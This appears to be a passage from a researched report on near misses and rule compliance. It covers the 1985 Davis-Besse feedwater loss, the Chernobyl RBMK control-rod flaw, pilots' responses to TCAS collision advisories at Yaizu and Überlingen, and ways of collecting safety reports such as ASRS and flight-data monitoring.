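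The shift supervisor corrected the error within about a minute, and it would hardly have mattered if the other equipment had worked. But both auxiliary pumps had stopped, and the valves that the false signal had closed would not reopen from the control room. The NRC team concluded that simple tests could have revealed the likely causes of both faults, but the plant had apparently never run them.

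The crew now had to restore the water supply by hand. Two equipment operators broke the company's rule against running to reach the auxiliary pumps, three levels below, where one threw the other the key to a padlocked hatch. Two more went to open the locked valves. At the pumps, the first pair could not get steam into the turbines because neither had done the job before. A more experienced colleague eventually opened the steam valves with a wrench.

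Meanwhile, the assistant shift supervisor decided to use the small electric pump, which needed no steam. Operators had been able to start it with a single switch until January, when the company isolated it because its pipes ran through the auxiliary pump rooms, where a break could cause damage. This was a reasonable way to protect one safeguard, but it made another much harder to use. The assistant supervisor had to open four valves and insert fuses, at four different places. Operators who had walked through the task had needed 15 to 20 minutes, but the assistant supervisor took about four.

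The operators could also have cooled the core by "feed and bleed", which means locking open the relief valve and vents and pumping in fresh water, so that the escaping water carries the heat away. This would have released radioactive water inside the containment building and closed the plant for days of cleaning. The emergency procedure required it if there was no feedwater and both steam generators were dry. One operator recommended it twice. The operations superintendent told the shift supervisor by telephone to prepare for it if an auxiliary pump was not working within a minute.

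The supervisor waited, later calling it "a pretty drastic step" and saying that it should not come before the procedure required it. The procedure had required it for at least 2 minutes 39 seconds before the electric pump began to supply water, but apparently nobody in the control room fully realised this. A steam generator counted as dry when its water fell below 8 inches, on a gauge that ran from 0 to 250 inches. It also counted as dry if its pressure was below 960 pounds per square inch and falling, but no recorder in the control room showed the trend. A computer display could have shown both conditions, but it was already out of service before the event, and NRC rules did not require it to work.

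The NRC team counted the delay as an operator error, though it looks more defensible given that colleagues were about to restore the water, and did. The crew and managers also believed that they had about 30 minutes before they needed to act. A draft analysis by the manufacturer in 1981 had found that, on cautious assumptions, the core would begin to uncover after about 37 minutes if nobody did anything. But waiting 30 minutes was risky, because in every case where action at that point saved the core, the analysis assumed that the electric pump was available, and on 9 June it had no fuses. Without that pump, opening the relief valve and starting two other pumps at 30 minutes would have delayed the uncovering to a little over an hour but not prevented it.

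The team expected operators elsewhere to hesitate too. It recommended precise instructions for any step with a large economic cost, so that a crew would not have to decide during an emergency whether to take it.

The crew had learned some lessons from Three Mile Island. During the event the relief valve stuck open again, and the panel again showed only that the valve had been signaled to close, not whether it had. The operator thought it had closed, but started to close the second valve 24 seconds later as a precaution, which stopped the leak. The crews of 1977 and 1979 had taken 20 minutes and more than two hours to do the same. The NRC team considered training in how the plant behaves during such disturbances the most useful change since Three Mile Island. A new monitor detected flow through the relief valve, but the operator did not look at it and could not have read its small dial from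 about seven feet away.

The crew's first report to the NRC was incomplete. A technical adviser, who had been asleep half a mile away when the reactor tripped, made the call at 2:11 a.m. The adviser mentioned the loss of feedwater but not that it had lasted nearly 12 minutes or that the steam generators had almost emptied. The people who knew this were busy keeping the plant stable.

The team's investigation supplied information missing from the call. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 85-50* (1985) gave other plants a preliminary account but required no action or reply. All reactor owners received the full findings on 5 August with the NRC's *Transmittal of NUREG-1154 Regarding the Davis-Besse Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater* (1985). *Root cause analysis of the June 9, 1985, Davis-Besse event* reports that the event began with a failed capacitor, but the NRC team blamed a history of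 superficial maintenance and troubleshooting. The team counted 12 malfunctions in about half an hour, some of which had happened before and whose causes had not been fixed.

### Ignalina and Chernobyl

The Soviet reactors at Chernobyl in Ukraine and Ignalina in Lithuania were a type called the RBMK. Their fuel sat in tubes of boiling water that ran through a large block of graphite. Graphite slows neutrons, which helps them split atoms. Water absorbs some neutrons, but steam absorbs fewer than liquid water does, so under some conditions extra boiling raised the power, which caused more boiling.

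The control rods also had a flaw. Most had a length of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a rod was fully out, this graphite stood in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the channel. Since graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the reaction there sped up before the absorbing part arrived. If enough rods were fully out, pressing the emergency shutdown button could cause a power surge. The rods took 18 seconds to go in completely.

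Soviet specialists measured this effect in late 1983, while starting up the first reactor at Ignalina and the fourth at Chernobyl. Nothing had come close to causing harm, so this was a hazard, not a near miss. The specialists proposed changing the rods and, until then, limiting how many the operators could withdraw completely. The reactor's chief designer told all RBMK plants that such a limit was coming, but never imposed it. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) explains that there seems to have been a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never occur. This report, known as INSAG-7, is by the advisory group that later described the five levels of defence in depth.

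One existing rule offered some protection by requiring operators to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core and to shut the reactor down at once if this margin fell lower. Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's deputy chief engineer, explained in Nuclear Engineering International that the rule followed an accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975, and that staff thought it was for keeping the power evenly distributed. The advisory group agrees that staff did not know the more important reason, that a low margin increased the danger from boiling. A low margin also meant that more rods would start from the top. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk, and each calculation took 10 to 15 minutes.

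On 26 April 1986 the crew of Chernobyl's fourth reactor was testing a safety feature, the use of a slowing turbine to power cooling pumps during a blackout. The reactor had entered service in 1983 without this test. The plan called for 700 megawatts of heat, but at 12:28 a.m. the power fell to about 30 megawatts. Xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core. The crew withdrew more control rods to raise the power again, reached only 200 megawatts, and went ahead with the test anyway. A calculation after the accident put the reactivity margin, measured as the equivalent number of control rods still in the core, at eight.

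The test began at 1:23:04 a.m. Thirty-six seconds later, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. A Soviet commission, whose findings INSAG-7 reproduces, could not establish why and found no reason for a shutdown in the instrument readings. Within three seconds, alarms indicated a rapid rise in power. Six seconds after that, another alarm indicated that pressure was rising around the core, and the reactor was soon destroyed. The advisory group was not certain what started the surge but thought the rods had probably been decisive.

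In 1986 Soviet experts had blamed the accident almost entirely on the operators, and the advisory group's first account, INSAG-1, had relied on what they said. INSAG-7 revised the main accusations:

| What the crew did | INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off emergency core cooling | Violation | Allowed with the chief engineer's approval, which the crew had; no effect on the accident |
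| Blocked the automatic trip for the loss of both turbines | The trip would have saved the reactor | Procedures required this at low power; the trip might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| Left the trip for low water in the steam drums at its lower setting | Protection disabled | A technical violation, but protection remained; no effect |
| Ran the reactor below 700 megawatts | Forbidden | No such rule existed, although it should have |
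| Let the rod margin fall too low | Violation | Violation, and far more dangerous than the crew knew |

In its revised report, the advisory group still considered critical actions by the operators "most ill judged", above all their decision to change the test on the spot when the reactor was not in the planned condition. It also criticised them for leaving emergency cooling off for about 11 hours while the test was delayed. It added that even well-designed rods would have been slow to reduce the power, because almost all the rods were fully out.

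The advisory group still faulted the crew for running the reactor with its cooling water very close to boiling as it entered the core. Dyatlov, who was in the control room that night and had an obvious interest in the verdict, replied in Nuclear Engineering International that the regulations allowed this and that operators could not avoid it. He argued that if a reactor could explode in such conditions, the right response was to prohibit its operation rather than explain the danger to the staff.

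The criticism of the improvised test seems fair, because stopping would have been prudent even without knowledge of the flaw. But the Soviet commission supports much of Dyatlov's case. It described how an automatic power reduction from normal operation could bring the margin below 15 rods in about an hour, with no mistake by the crew. The rule then required a shutdown, which could cause the same disaster. Less than a month and a half after the accident, the authorities announced measures that included extra neutron absorbers, a larger rod margin and a ban on withdrawing most rods completely. The commission took this as evidence that the designers had known both the danger and how to reduce it.

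### How the cases compare

Somebody knew about a weakness before each of the later events. Babcock & Wilcox had Dunn's memo, Salem had records of earlier breaker failures, Toledo Edison had identified the confusing buttons, and the Soviet designers had measured the effect of the rods, so a lack of data was not the main obstacle. Hindsight exaggerates this pattern, since investigators search for earlier warnings after something goes wrong, and nobody knows how many similar warnings were not followed by such an event.

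Stricter compliance would have helped more in some of these cases than in others. The crews who cut back the emergency pumps in 1977 and 1979 were acting on their training, so the guidance had to change. At Salem the operators did the right thing, but the review afterwards lacked discipline. At Davis-Besse in 1985 the procedure for feed and bleed was sound, but the crew could not clearly tell when it applied, and following it meant a certain loss for an uncertain benefit. At Chernobyl, obeying the rule on rods early enough might have prevented the accident, but the operators had to weigh the rule against finishing a test and did not know that following the rule affected whether the shutdown button would work.

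How quickly warnings arrived also mattered, but speed was not enough. Other American plants received the findings on Salem within a month and those on the 1985 event at Davis-Besse within two, but the crew at Three Mile Island had still received no warning about the pumps 18 months after the 1977 event. The Soviet designer's letter reached the RBMK plants two years before the accident. However, the restriction it announced was never imposed, and nobody changed the operating procedures or explained the danger to the operators.

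## Aviation: collision warnings that pilots do not follow

The crew at Davis-Besse had minutes to decide whether to use a safeguard they disliked, but pilots who receive a collision warning have only seconds to respond. Most airliners carry TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which warns pilots about nearby aircraft and, if a collision looks likely, instructs them to climb, descend or level off. It is a last resort if controllers and pilots have failed to keep aircraft apart by other means. *TCAS RA not followed*, a presentation by Blajev and Drozdowski for the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, estimates that TCAS II reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about five. The reduction would be greater if more pilots followed the instructions.

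### How TCAS II works

Airliners carry a transponder, a radio that replies automatically to queries. TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second. The delay before a reply gives the distance, and the reply includes the other aircraft's altitude. TCAS calculates the closing speed from successive replies, then divides the distance by that speed to estimate the time until the two aircraft are closest. Two aircraft 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots, or 12 nautical miles a minute, have 50 seconds.

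When the time falls below a first threshold and the altitudes are too close, or soon will be, a voice in the cockpit calls "Traffic, traffic". This traffic advisory helps the pilots find the other aircraft and prepare to act. Below a second threshold, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as "Climb, climb", and the instruments show the required vertical speed. TCAS never advises a turn. In the two cases described below, the traffic advisories came 50 to 53 seconds before the aircraft met, and the resolution advisories came 36 or 37 seconds before.

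If both aircraft have TCAS II, the units exchange data so that one crew receives an advisory to climb and the other an advisory to descend. According to IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), guidance for airlines, pilots should start to respond within five seconds and then accelerate up or down at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity.

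Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude and receive advisories 35 seconds before they would meet. The advisories usually require a climb or descent of 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. If each crew takes five seconds to react and each aircraft takes about three to accelerate, each can move roughly 700 feet vertically in that time. If both crews obey, the aircraft pass about 1,400 feet apart. If one crew obeys and the other stays level, they pass about 700 feet apart. But if one crew obeys and the other does the opposite of its advisory at the same rate, both aircraft climb or descend together and stay at the same altitude as each other.

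TCAS has no data on what controllers have told the pilots, so it can issue an advisory when nothing is wrong. For example, an aircraft may be climbing at 2,400 feet a minute and be 200 feet below its assigned altitude. Unless it levels off, it will take 30 seconds to reach the next altitude in use, which is 1,000 feet above the assigned one. The pilots intend to level off, but TCAS may still issue a "Level off" advisory if another aircraft is at that higher altitude.

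### Yaizu and Überlingen

Two encounters, 17 months apart, began with much the same conflict between a controller and TCAS:

| Aircraft | Controller's instruction | TCAS advisory | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yaizu: Boeing 747 | Descend | Climb | Descended |
| Yaizu: DC-10 | Turn right (the crew did not respond) | Descend | Descended, then pulled up at the last moment |
| Überlingen: Tupolev Tu-154 | Descend | Climb | Descended |
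| Überlingen: Boeing 757 | None about the conflict | Descend | Descended |

On 31 January 2001, a Japan Airlines 747 with 427 people on board was climbing away from Tokyo while a DC-10 of the same airline, with 250 on board, cruised towards it at 37,000 feet. A trainee controller and the supervisor had forgotten about the DC-10. An alert was supposed to appear on their radar display three minutes before the aircraft came closer than the rules allowed, but it appeared two and a half minutes late because the software could not account for the 747's turn. The trainee meant to tell the DC-10 to descend but used the 747's flight number.

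The 747's captain had already begun to descend when the advisory to climb sounded, and kept descending. Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission found several reasons. The captain had the DC-10 in sight and assumed that the controller could see all the traffic. The captain had also reduced the engines to idle and feared that pulling up might stall the aircraft. But the 747 could have climbed by trading speed for height. If it had, it would have been at 37,800 feet when the two aircraft met, according to Eurocontrol's ACAS II Bulletin *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022). That is about 2,000 feet above where they actually passed.

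Visibility was excellent and each crew could see the other aircraft, but at that speed and height pilots find it almost impossible to judge by eye how another aircraft is moving until it is very close. At the last moment the DC-10's pilots pulled up and the 747's captain pushed the nose down. The Japanese commission estimated that the aircraft passed 135 metres apart, with a height difference of 130 feet (40 metres). The sudden dive injured 100 people on the 747, nine of them seriously. These injuries made Yaizu officially an accident, but it was also a near miss, since a collision could have killed all 677 people on the two aircraft.

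On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev and a cargo Boeing 757, both under the control of the Zurich centre, were approaching each other near Überlingen in southern Germany. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, the controller noticed the conflict too late and told the Tupolev to descend. Its crew kept descending after TCAS issued an advisory to climb. The 757's crew received an advisory to descend, began to follow it within about two seconds, and descended faster when TCAS issued a further advisory to do so. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

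In both cases, the controllers did not know in time what TCAS had advised. At Yaizu they twice told the DC-10 to turn, told a nonexistent flight to descend, and finally told the 747 to climb, all without a reply. The DC-10's crew reported the advisory about ten seconds after the two aircraft had passed each other. At Überlingen the 757's crew reported theirs 13 seconds before the collision.

BFU also blamed the company that ran the Zurich centre. For years its managers had tolerated one controller working alone during quiet periods at night while the other rested.

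### What the rules said

Before the Yaizu encounter, American and British authorities had advised pilots to follow TCAS when it conflicted with a controller's instruction. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets worldwide standards, was less clear. The Japanese commission found that ICAO warned against moving contrary to an advisory in its technical guidance on the equipment but not in its rules for aircraft operation, which also did not establish that pilots should normally comply. BFU later described the rules of ICAO, national authorities and airlines as incomplete and in places contradictory.

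Japan Airlines required its pilots to follow an advisory unless the captain considered it unsafe, and the 747's captain did. The airline had explained the danger of manoeuvring against an advisory in the aircraft's flight manual, but not in the manuals pilots used day to day. The captain had attended a class in 1998 that included a video about this danger. In the simulator, however, the airline's 747 crews practised advisories at 5,000 or 11,000 feet, and never with a controller telling them to do the opposite.

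In June 2001 the Japanese investigators sent interim proposals to their transport minister, and in September the airline told its pilots to comply with advisories immediately. Changing the worldwide rules took longer. The investigators' final report, dated 12 July 2002, asked ICAO to state that pilots should follow an advisory even when a controller instructs otherwise, and to warn them against moving in the direction opposite to the advisory. It also asked that crews tell the controller promptly, before the conflict is over.

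That was eleven days after the collision at Überlingen. Fullbrook (2002) reported in the magazine Flight International that the investigators would press the case with ICAO officials in Montreal. An earlier request might not have saved the 71 people who died, since a new rule would still have had to reach the Tupolev's crew through their own authorities, airline and training.

ICAO then amended its rules, and pilots must now follow an advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. If the advisory takes them off their assigned path, they must tell the controller at once, and the controller must not try to redirect them until they report that they are returning to that path. A few warnings still take priority over the advisory, including stall and terrain warnings.

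Engineers changed the equipment too. The version of TCAS on both aircraft at Yaizu could not reverse its advisories in an encounter like that one. Version 7.1, now compulsory in Europe, can reverse them if one crew flies against its advisory. It also replaced the advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with the plainer "Level off, level off".

### What radar recordings show

Accident reports cannot be used to measure how often pilots disregard advisories, because investigators rarely examine the encounters that end well. The Eurocontrol study *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) therefore used 12 months of radar recordings from the busy airspace of western and central Europe, covering more than nine million flight hours. When TCAS issues an advisory, the transponder sends the details to the ground, so the researchers could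 compare each advisory with what the aircraft did next.

They examined 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, and could assess all but 144. They first checked whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory. Only 38% had, and another 34% were still moving opposite to the required direction.

The eight-second test is harsh because it can fail pilots who respond exactly as the standard assumes. A pilot in level flight who takes the permitted five seconds to react and then accelerates as expected reaches 1,500 feet a minute after 8.1 seconds, and so narrowly fails. With the same response, an aircraft climbing at 2,100 feet a minute when it receives a "Level off" advisory would still be climbing at about 650 feet a minute after eight seconds, which the test could count as moving the opposite way. Level-off advisories accounted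 for 315 of the 348 opposite responses.

The researchers therefore repeated the test at 12 seconds for advisories that lasted that long. They also devised a second method after other experts raised concerns. This method allows for the aircraft's initial vertical speed, the pilot's reaction time and the expected acceleration. It counts a response as opposite only if the aircraft changed its vertical speed in the wrong direction.

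| Response | First method, 8 seconds | First method, 12 seconds | Second method, 8 seconds | Second method, 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| None | not counted separately | not counted separately | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

The second method seems fairer, and it suggests that few pilots do the opposite of what the advisory says, as the crews of the 747 and the Tupolev did. Michalski and Drozdowski also thought the first method might overcount opposite responses, though they wanted data recorded on board to confirm this. Even by the second method, pilots fully followed only a little over half of the advisories.

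Results were worse for advisories to climb or descend, which pilots followed in at most about a third of cases. Crews in level flight did especially badly. In 24 of 38 cases, they made no detectable response within eight seconds.

The effect of not following an advisory depends on its type. Many level-off advisories go to aircraft that are about to level off anyway, and in close encounters with these advisories, even aircraft whose crews responded late usually passed several hundred feet apart. Responding made more difference when the advisory was to climb or descend. Among aircraft that passed within a nautical mile of each other, the vertical gap averaged 393 feet when crews followed an advisory to descend and 250 feet when they did not respond. These averages are rough because they come from only five and nine cases. One crew that did not respond to an advisory to climb passed the other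 aircraft with a vertical gap of 24 feet.

Radar cannot show why a pilot responded late or not at all. The trace looks the same whether the pilots missed the advisory, chose to ignore it, or waited because they expected to reach their assigned altitude in a few seconds. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common view that pilots often delay levelling off for this last reason, but did not investigate motives. Radar timing is also imprecise because the tracking system updates only every four seconds and smooths the data.

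The same recordings also showed that some flights had resolution advisories switched off. Pilots can set TCAS to give only traffic advisories, which is appropriate after some equipment failures. In two weeks of data, 696 of 122,068 airline flights (0.6%) reported this mode for at least five minutes above 10,000 feet. The researchers believed that most of these crews had selected it by mistake. Crews could easily overlook the error because the display still shows the surrounding traffic.

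### What pilots report

Pilots themselves report a much lower rate of non-compliance. At the end of 2016, IATA and Eurocontrol ran a voluntary online survey that drew about 3,800 responses. According to Blajev and Drozdowski, 37% of the respondents had received a resolution advisory in the previous five years, and 15% of those had failed to follow one. They estimated that pilots do not follow about 11% of advisories.

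That 11% is not directly comparable with the radar results. The survey was worldwide, relied on memory and included many advisories close to the ground, where following one can be dangerous. The pilots who chose to answer may also have been unusually interested in safety. Most importantly, pilots judged their own responses, so someone who began to climb after seven seconds, at half the required rate, could honestly remember having followed the advisory.

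The two sources differ far more on weak responses than on advisories that pilots ignored or opposed. Of the survey respondents who had not followed an advisory, 46% had made no manoeuvre and 6% had moved the opposite way. If the same shares apply to the 11% of advisories, pilots ignored or opposed about 6% of all advisories, compared with 10% in the radar study's second method at eight seconds. Weak responses made up about 4% in the survey and 31% in the radar study. The most likely explanation is that many pilots do not realise that they responded too slowly or too gently. If so, voluntary reports will not reveal the problem.

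The survey is more useful on pilots' motives. The most common main reason for not following an advisory, given by 45%, was that the pilot could see the other aircraft or was avoiding it by eye. Another 15% said that the advisory was too brief, 11% that they were close to the ground, and 5% that they did not trust TCAS. The aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one TCAS has detected. Even when it is, the pilot can misjudge its movement, as the 747's captain did at Yaizu. Relying on sight is still tempting because it nearly always works.

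The radar study found poor compliance even at cruising altitudes, so being able to see other aircraft does not fully explain why pilots disregard advisories. Many people in aviation believe that pilots mostly disregard them at low altitude, where other aircraft are easier to see, and the survey gives this some support. In the survey, 46% of the advisories that pilots had not followed correctly came below 3,000 feet, compared with 14% of those they had followed.

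### Improving compliance

Resolution advisories are too rare for pilots to learn from experience. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020), an article on the first edition of the radar study, reports one for every 6,567 flight hours, or about one every nine years for a pilot who flies 700 hours a year. Simulator training is therefore important, and it may work better when pilots don't expect the advisory. In the survey, 58% of pilots who had not followed an advisory correctly had known in advance that their last exercise would include one, compared with 46% of pilots who had followed theirs. The difference could have other causes, but an exercise that pilots expect gives them little practice in reacting quickly.

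Airlines can also check responses against onboard data, which are more precise than radar, and tell crews how they did. This could correct weak responses that pilots do not notice. Many airlines already do this. They typically keep the results private, according to Drozdowski and Michalski, so nobody can use the results to measure compliance across the industry. The radar recordings date from 2020 or earlier, so they cannot show whether training and monitoring have improved pilots' responses since.

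Another approach is to prevent unnecessary advisories. If pilots slow their climb or descent as they near the assigned altitude, TCAS is less likely to predict a collision with an aircraft at the next altitude. Controllers sometimes make this impossible by telling pilots to keep up their vertical speed. FlightGlobal reports that the international controllers' association asked its members to avoid such instructions unless they are necessary. Airbus offers a function that reduces the number of advisories in congested airspace. About 65% of the advisories in the radar study were to level off, so these measures could prevent many advisories. Pilots would then also have less reason to treat advisories as false alarms.

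The most direct remedy is to let the autopilot fly the advisory. Pilots of most aircraft have to disconnect the autopilot and respond by hand, but on Airbus aircraft with the right equipment, the autopilot flies the manoeuvre at the required vertical speed. This removes the pilot's reaction time and reduces the risk of overreaction. Michalski and Drozdowski found no clear difference in compliance between Airbus and Boeing aircraft, but they did not analyse aircraft with this function separately, so their results do not show how well it works.

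Automation also makes the pilots' supervisory job harder. IATA and EUROCONTROL tell them to watch the autopilot throughout the manoeuvre and take over if it does not hold the required speed, so they must still know the correct response. The autopilot also cannot respond if it is off. At Yaizu, the 747's captain had disconnected it to obey the controller, three seconds before the advisory to climb.

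## How near misses are collected

The main ways to collect near misses are mandatory reports, confidential reports, automatic recording, observation of ordinary work, and interviews. These methods have gaps; for example, radar recordings and pilot surveys each capture only part of how crews respond to collision warnings.

### Mandatory reports

US nuclear plants must report certain events whether or not anyone was hurt. Under *Licensee event report system*, a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations first published five months after the Salem breaker failures, the company that runs a plant has 60 days from discovering such an event to send the NRC a written report. Reportable events include any shutdown that the plant's operating limits required, most automatic or manual uses of the main safety systems, and any condition that could have stopped equipment from shutting down the reactor or removing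 its decay heat. The company must also report a single cause that disables two independent channels of a safety system, as poor maintenance did to Salem's two breakers. The rule applies at any power level, so it covers low-power events like the one at Davis-Besse in 1977.

The company has to explain the event clearly enough that a reader who knows reactors but not that plant can understand it. It gives the order and times of events, the cause of each failure or human error if known, how staff discovered the problem, any similar earlier events at the plant, and what it plans to change. It must also list other equipment that could have done the failed equipment's job, which helps readers judge how much protection was left. The NRC uses the reports to look for trends and precursors and to pass operating experience to other plants.

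The NRC learns about operator practice from these reports mainly when it contributes to a listed event. Another rule allows staff to knowingly depart from the operating limits in an emergency if nothing else would protect the public in time, and the company must report those departures too. The NRC is much less likely to hear of a shortcut that staff take every day without triggering a safety system.

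A company does not have to report a failed component as a threat to a safety function if backup equipment in the same system was working. This exemption keeps minor faults out of the record, but it can also keep out early warnings. If Salem's staff had found a worn relay in one breaker during a routine test, the exemption might have applied, even if the other breaker had the same undiscovered problem.

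A legal duty to report a near miss does not guarantee a report. In *Self-Reporting Untoward Events to External Controllers*, Etienne (2010) examined a French chemical plant that failed to make a required report. He sought an explanation mainly in the managers' motives.

The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency run the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, through which countries share reports of events at nuclear plants. A national coordinator in each participating country, usually at the regulator, selects events that could teach something to plants elsewhere and submits a report on their causes and lessons. Regulators and plant operators can read the full reports, and the agencies publish summaries for the public. An event enters the system only if the plant notices and reports it and the coordinator selects it. The collection is therefore useful for finding weaknesses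 that other plants may share, but not for estimating how common those weaknesses are.

### Confidential reports

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a controller's clearance while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that a United crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier, narrowly missed the mountain and landed safely. United told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

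The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. It then asked NASA to run a new one, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), to separate reporting from enforcement. The ASRS opened in April 1976.

Anyone involved in aviation can file a report. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each one within five working days and look for urgent hazards. They group reports about the same event, choose some for full analysis, and may phone the author to clarify details. They then return the strip of the form that carries the author's name and address, remove anything else that could identify the author, classify the event with standard codes, and add it to a public database. NASA then destroys the original. This protects authors well, but it also prevents anyone from contacting them later with new questions.

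The FAA encourages reporting by limiting punishment. It can still find that someone who files a report broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend their licence if the violation was inadvertent, they had no other violation in the previous five years, and they sent the report within 10 days of the violation or of becoming aware of it. Accidents, crimes and cases that reveal a lack of competence do not qualify.

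This offer covers only "inadvertent" violations, so it does less to encourage reports of deliberate bypasses. It protects a pilot who forgot a checklist, but not one who always recites it from memory to save time. The second pilot can still report in confidence, but reporting won't protect them from punishment if the FAA learns of the habit some other way.

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now usually receives more than 10,000. *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), an issue of NASA's monthly newsletter, lists 11,992 reports for June 2026, almost half of them from airline and air taxi pilots. By April 2026, ASRS had received more than 2.3 million reports, and NASA had sent more than 8,150 alerts to organisations that could fix a hazard, or about one for every 280 reports. NASA cannot order anyone to act, but some fixes are easy. After a 2023 alert about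 taxiway markings at Los Angeles, for example, the airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge.

Reports can also explain events that a recording would only detect. In the same newsletter, the captain of a business jet approaching Hayward, California, describes receiving a resolution advisory about a small aircraft below. The captain could see the aircraft and thought there was no conflict, but followed the advisory anyway. The captain adds that advisories are common there, especially at weekends, because pilots of small aircraft use a narrow corridor to avoid both controlled airspace and high ground. Radar would have recorded the crew's response to this advisory, but not the captain's explanation of why advisories keep occurring there. NASA does not verify the reports it publishes, so that explanation would need to be investigated before it could be treated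 as an established cause.

The remedies that reporters suggest also need checking. *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, a handbook chapter, quotes an ASRS report by a pilot who landed with the wheels up because a new noise-cancelling headset had blocked out the warning horn. Three people tested the headset on the ground and found the same problem. The pilot recommended uncovering one ear for landing. But another pilot complained to CHIRP, the British counterpart of ASRS, that some airlines' crews routinely flew with one ear uncovered and often had to ask each other to repeat things. The first pilot had identified a real conflict between the headset and the warning horn, but the proposed workaround created another risk and left the headset unchanged.

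Companies, like individuals, may want confidentiality. On 28 October 2026 the FAA issued Order 8070.2, which protects information that airlines, manufacturers, unions and others voluntarily share through the U.S. Aviation Safety Team, a partnership between industry and government. The public generally cannot obtain this information under the Freedom of Information Act, though the FAA may release summaries or versions with identities removed (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*). The order covers safety reports, risk assessments, meeting records and information about whether companies have adopted recommended improvements, but it does not change ASRS.

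The FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) gives two reasons for protecting the information companies share: they would be reluctant to share sensitive information that might become public, and early information may be incomplete or unreliable. These are good reasons to protect unconfirmed reports, because companies do not have to provide them. They are less convincing for information about improvements, because outsiders need that information to check whether companies acted on what they learned. The proposal also does not protect information about people who knowingly broke a regulation, so it shares the ASRS offer's weakness of giving deliberate bypasses the least protection.

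### Automatic recording

Airliners continuously record their speed, altitude, engine power and many other measurements. In flight-data monitoring, an airline collects these recordings after ordinary flights, and software picks out every time a measurement crossed a set threshold. Nobody has to notice or admit an event for it to be counted. The airline can divide the number of events by the number of flights to get a rate, which depends on where it sets the thresholds. ICAO's *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (2002), a manual that compares several methods, says the recordings show how often and where such events occur but not what people did to cause them.

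One common use is to find unstable approaches, in which an aircraft close to landing is too fast, too slow, descending too steeply or off its proper path. Airlines require the crew to go around, which means climbing away to try the landing again. In *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report to the Flight Safety Foundation, Blajev and Curtis (2017) estimate that 3.5 to 4% of approaches are unstable and that crews go around in only about 3% of those. The estimates come from several earlier sources, some of which relied on observers in the cockpit.

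Recordings cannot explain why so few crews comply, so the project surveyed 2,340 pilots. The pilots did not consider the criteria for going around realistic and had little awareness of the risks of landing from an unstable approach. According to observers' figures in *Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013), 87% of unstable approaches ended in an uneventful landing, 10% in a landing that was long, short or well off the centreline, and 3% in a go-around. Pilots who continued therefore landed without trouble about nine times in ten (87/97), and this experience may contribute to both survey findings.

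Going around carries risks too. Flight crews report that about 1 in 10 go-arounds has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits. This can't be directly compared with the 10% figure for poor landings, because neither figure measures how dangerous the outcomes were, but a pilot could reasonably doubt that the rule always requires the safer choice. Blajev and Curtis accepted that the rule might prompt go-arounds from approaches with very little risk, and proposed new criteria for airlines to try.

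They still called non-compliance arguably the greatest threat to flight safety, and estimated that going around could prevent about half of all accidents. The estimate is shaky because it depends on a figure of just over 80% that they describe in one place as the avoidable share of runway excursions (when an aircraft runs off the runway) and in another as the avoidable share of all approach and landing accidents. If the figure applies only to excursions, which they put at 33% of accidents, going around could prevent about 27% of accidents. They also report that just over half of landing excursions followed a fully stable approach, so an airline that monitored only unstable approaches would have had no warning of these.

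Some airlines have unstable approach rates below 1%. According to Werfelman, they typically require the aircraft to be stable by 1,500 feet, which gives pilots more time to correct their speed. They also learn about circumstances missing from the recordings by talking to pilots who have flown unstable approaches.

### Observation of ordinary work

In a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), a trained observer sits in a spare cockpit seat during ordinary flights. The observer notes threats, such as thunderstorms or a controller's mistake, along with the crew's errors and how the crew dealt with both. Crews take part voluntarily, and the airline cannot punish them for what the observer sees. Researchers at the University of Texas developed the method in the early 1990s to find out whether pilots used the teamwork skills from their training. According to ICAO, audits at more than ten airlines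 showed that actual practice was quite different from what training departments depicted.

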